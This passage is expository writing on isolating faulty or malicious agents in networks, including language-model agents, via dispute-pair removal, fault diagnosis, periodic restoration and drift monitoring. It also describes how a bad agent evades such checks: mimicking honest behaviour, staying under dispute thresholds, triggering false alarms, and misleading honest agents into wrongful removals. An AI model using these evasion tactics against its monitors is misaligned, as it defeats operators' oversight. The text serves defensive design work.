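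Bakshi and colleagues prove that no method of this kind that works when every agent is honest can also prevent such an attack, because the bad agent does exactly what an honest agent with those data would do. A lower δ would reduce the damage but cause false alarms if honest agents do differ that much.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on 20 agents that learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were rotated. The agents formed two groups of ten joined by two links. Without an adversary, the method did better than two robust methods. When one agent added random noise to its parameters, the model got worse as the noise grew, but the checks could detect the attack. However, the researchers had chosen the checks' sensitivity using a run without an attack, taking the highest setting that raised no alarm. The test therefore doesn't show how often the checks would raise false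 alarms on new data.

### Removing both agents in a dispute

Filters such as W-MSR work without detecting or identifying bad agents. They limit every agent's influence in every round but never end a bad agent's influence, so they don't strictly isolate it. They also discard honest information in every round, even if there are no bad agents. Removing suspects is more disruptive at the time, but it only has to happen a limited number of times.

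Hirt, Maurer and Przydatek (2000), in *Efficient Secure Multi-party Computation*, use removal to speed up calculations on private data. An example would be ten companies that want to know their average wage without revealing what each one pays. Earlier methods guarded against cheating at every step, which took an amount of communication of the order of n⁶ for each multiplication. Hirt and colleagues reduce this to the order of n³ by dividing the calculation into segments and checking for faults at the end of each one:

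1. Every agent announces whether it noticed an inconsistency.
2. If any agent did, the agents look for two whose statements contradict each other. At least one of the two must be bad.
3. They remove both and repeat the segment.

Each removal takes out at least one bad agent, so the agents repeat at most f segments.

Finding the pair takes a few public statements. Suppose X gives Y and Z numbers that should match. Y sends its number to Z, and Z reports a mismatch. All three then announce what Y's number was.

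- If Y and Z announce the same number, either Y sent something else or Z's complaint was false, so the agents remove Y and Z.
- If Y and Z announce different numbers and X disagrees with Z, they remove X and Z.
- If Y and Z announce different numbers and X agrees with Z, then X disagrees with Y, so they remove X and Y.

The agents make these announcements through a broadcast procedure that gives every honest agent the same version, so they all remove the same pair. Without signatures, this requires n > 3f, and the condition has to survive each removal. After d disputes, n − 2d agents remain and at most f − d of them are bad. The margin is then

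$$(n-2d)-3(f-d) = (n-3f)+d$$

If the margin is positive at the start, it grows by one with each dispute. The table shows the worst case for ten agents with f = 3.

| Disputes | Agents left | Most that can be bad | Margin above the one-third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

After three disputes, the procedure has removed six agents, three of them honest. The four that remain are all honest, although they may never know which of the six were bad. Four agents are just enough to finish the calculation, because the procedure divides each secret so that any four agents, but no fewer, can recover it.

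An honest agent loses less from being removed here than it would in a network of learners, because its input is already part of the calculation and it still receives the result. When a learner leaves a network, the network loses the data that learner would have contributed later.

The agents could wait for more evidence instead. An honest agent can only be in dispute with bad agents, so with f = 3 it is in dispute with at most three others. An agent in dispute with four must be bad, and the others can remove only that agent. This is how the thermometers identified E after C and D had contradicted it. But a careful bad agent can stop at three disputes and stay in the network, whereas immediate removal would exclude it after its first dispute.

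Hirt and colleagues point out that removal doesn't work against an adversary that can release some agents and take over others. It could release an agent just before its removal and corrupt a new one, so the number of bad agents would never fall.

### Narrowing the suspects to a group

Evidence can also point to a group of suspects. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, consider a computer made of units that test each other. A working unit always gives the right result, but a faulty one may report anything. All the results go to one place.

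Suppose five units, at most two of them faulty, form a ring in which each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. Unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty, and the other four units report no fault.

Unit 1 must be faulty. If it weren't, unit 5 would have given a false report and would be faulty itself. Unit 4 passed unit 5, so unit 4 would be faulty too, and so would unit 3, making three faulty units. Only unit 1 tested unit 2, so unit 2 could be good or faulty. Units 3, 4 and 5 are good, since a fault in any of them would again imply at least three faults. Taking out units 1 and 2 therefore removes every fault, possibly along with one good unit.

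Preparata and colleagues show that identifying every faulty unit in one round of testing, when up to t may be faulty, requires at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others. With only 2t units, two equal groups could each pass their own members and fail the others, and nobody could tell which group was faulty. Ten units with up to three faults need at least 30 tests, but 14 are enough if the goal is only to find one faulty unit, replace it and test again.

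Another way to save tests is to accept a group that contains all the faulty units but may also include good ones. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, study systems in which up to t faulty units can always be confined to a group of at most t + 1. They trace this measure to Friedman in 1975. A stricter version, t/t-diagnosis, limits the group to t units. With the same number of tests per unit, it may handle up to twice as many faults as full identification.

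With ten agents, three of them faulty, t/t-diagnosis would leave at least seven agents, all of them good, whereas removing pairs in dispute may leave only four. T/t-diagnosis can keep more agents because it makes much stronger assumptions, namely that good agents never misjudge one another and that someone trustworthy collects the results.

Language-model agents don't meet the first of these requirements. Suppose seven honest agents all test each other, and each result has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. They carry out 42 tests, so there is a 57% chance that at least one honest agent wrongly accuses another. The proof that unit 1 was faulty then no longer holds, because unit 5 could be good and still have made a mistake.

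### Restoring every agent in turn

An operator who has a clean copy of each agent can restore them all one after another, without any evidence about which are bad. Corruption then can't last longer than one full rotation in any agent. Unlike removal, this also works against an adversary that moves from one agent to another, as long as it doesn't move too fast.

In the system described by Hammar and Stadler, every computer has a protected part that attackers can't control. A group of ten computers can tolerate four bad ones while one is offline for repair. Suppose each computer is repaired every ten hours. An attacker who takes over a new computer every three hours can never hold more than four at once, but one who takes over a new computer every two hours can hold five, one more than the system can tolerate.

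Hammar and Stadler consider it inefficient to restore computers on a fixed schedule, because most of the computers restored are healthy. In their system, the protected part of each computer uses security alerts to estimate the probability that an attacker controls the exposed part, and restores that part when the probability passes a threshold. The system also sets a maximum time between restorations, so each computer is restored periodically even if the probability stays below the threshold. They report that, in tests with ten types of intrusion, their system had better availability and lower costs than existing systems.

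Restoring a learning agent from an earlier copy also erases everything the agent has learned since the copy was made. In the experiment by Helm and colleagues, each changing answer had a 4% chance of changing at each step. If an operator restored an agent from a copy 25 steps old, about 64% of those answers would have changed at least once since the copy was made.

A restored agent would have to relearn its recent lessons from its neighbours, some of which might still be corrupted. In the earlier model of faults that spread by message, a repair rate of 10%, equivalent to restoring one of ten agents per round, could leave two thirds of the network bad. Restoring all the agents at once would avoid reinfection from neighbours, but the network would have to stop, and every agent would lose its recent learning.

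Restoration also fails if the copy is bad. If the agents share a flaw in their base model, every fresh copy has the same flaw. Hammar and Stadler use different software on different computers to make shared flaws less likely.

### Cutting off agents that drift

Helm and colleagues don't combine their charts with removal or restoration, and Hirt and colleagues don't consider drift. Any role for drift monitoring in isolating bad agents is therefore an inference from their results, untested in the work described here.

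If the bad agents haven't been identified, an operator can respond to a network-wide alarm only by halting the network or restoring every agent from an earlier copy. The copy must date from before the trouble began, and the alarm doesn't show when that was. In the gradual attack simulated by Helm and colleagues, misbehaviour took 800 steps to reach full strength, so a copy made 200 steps before an alarm could already be corrupted. Restoring after false alarms would also erase useful learning. With limits of three standard deviations, an honest network that doesn't drift would lose its recent learning this way about once in 370 steps. An adversary could also set off the alarm on purpose to make the operator erase what the honest agents had learned.

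The operator can also compare agents with each other. Suppose honest agents are known never to differ by more than a certain amount. If two agents differ by more than that, at least one is bad, and the operator can remove both, as it would two agents in dispute. The one-third condition still holds for the same reason as before.

Like other peer comparisons, this method can catch slow drift and tolerates learning that the honest agents share, but it fails if the bad agent makes the honest agents drift with it.

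It is hard to guarantee that honest agents never differ by more than a known amount. Suppose ten thermometers in a greenhouse report the temperature where they hang, and up to three are bad. In spring, all the honest ones read within one degree of each other, so the operator sets the limit at two degrees. By summer, six honest thermometers read 21, while a seventh, next to a sunny window, correctly reads 24, which is three degrees away and over the limit. The three bad ones all report 22.5, which is within two degrees of every honest reading.

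Every bad thermometer is within 1.5 degrees of every honest one, so the only disputes are between the thermometer at the window and other honest ones. The operator removes the window thermometer and an honest one that reads 21, then concludes that at most two bad agents remain among the other eight. All three remain, and eight agents can tolerate only two, so a single mistaken removal has pushed the network past its limit without the bad agents doing anything unusual.

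The thermometer at the window is in dispute with six others, so counting disputes would still have identified it as bad under the rule that an honest agent has at most three.

If c removals each take out one bad agent and one honest one, and w removals each take out two honest ones, the network stays within the one-third limit only if

$$n-3f+c > 2w$$

Each mistaken removal therefore cancels the margin gained from two correct ones. With f = 3, a network of ten agents can't tolerate a mistake until after two correct removals, while a network of sixteen can tolerate three mistakes from the start.

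An adversary can cause such mistakes when the agents learn. A bad agent could teach false answers to only one honest agent, which would then start to disagree with the other honest agents. If the operator removes the misled agent together with another honest agent, the bad agent stays in the network.

An operator with clean copies of the two agents could restore them instead of removing them. An honest agent restored by mistake would lose some recent learning but keep its place in the network. Restoration would help the agent that learned false answers, but the thermometer at the window would immediately read 24 again, and the dispute would return.

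The operator could also raise the limit to five degrees. This would keep the thermometer at the window in the network, but it would also let the bad agents distort the result more. If the network reports a plain mean, three bad agents out of ten can shift it from the honest mean by up to 0.6 degrees with a limit of two degrees, and by up to 1.5 degrees with a limit of five.
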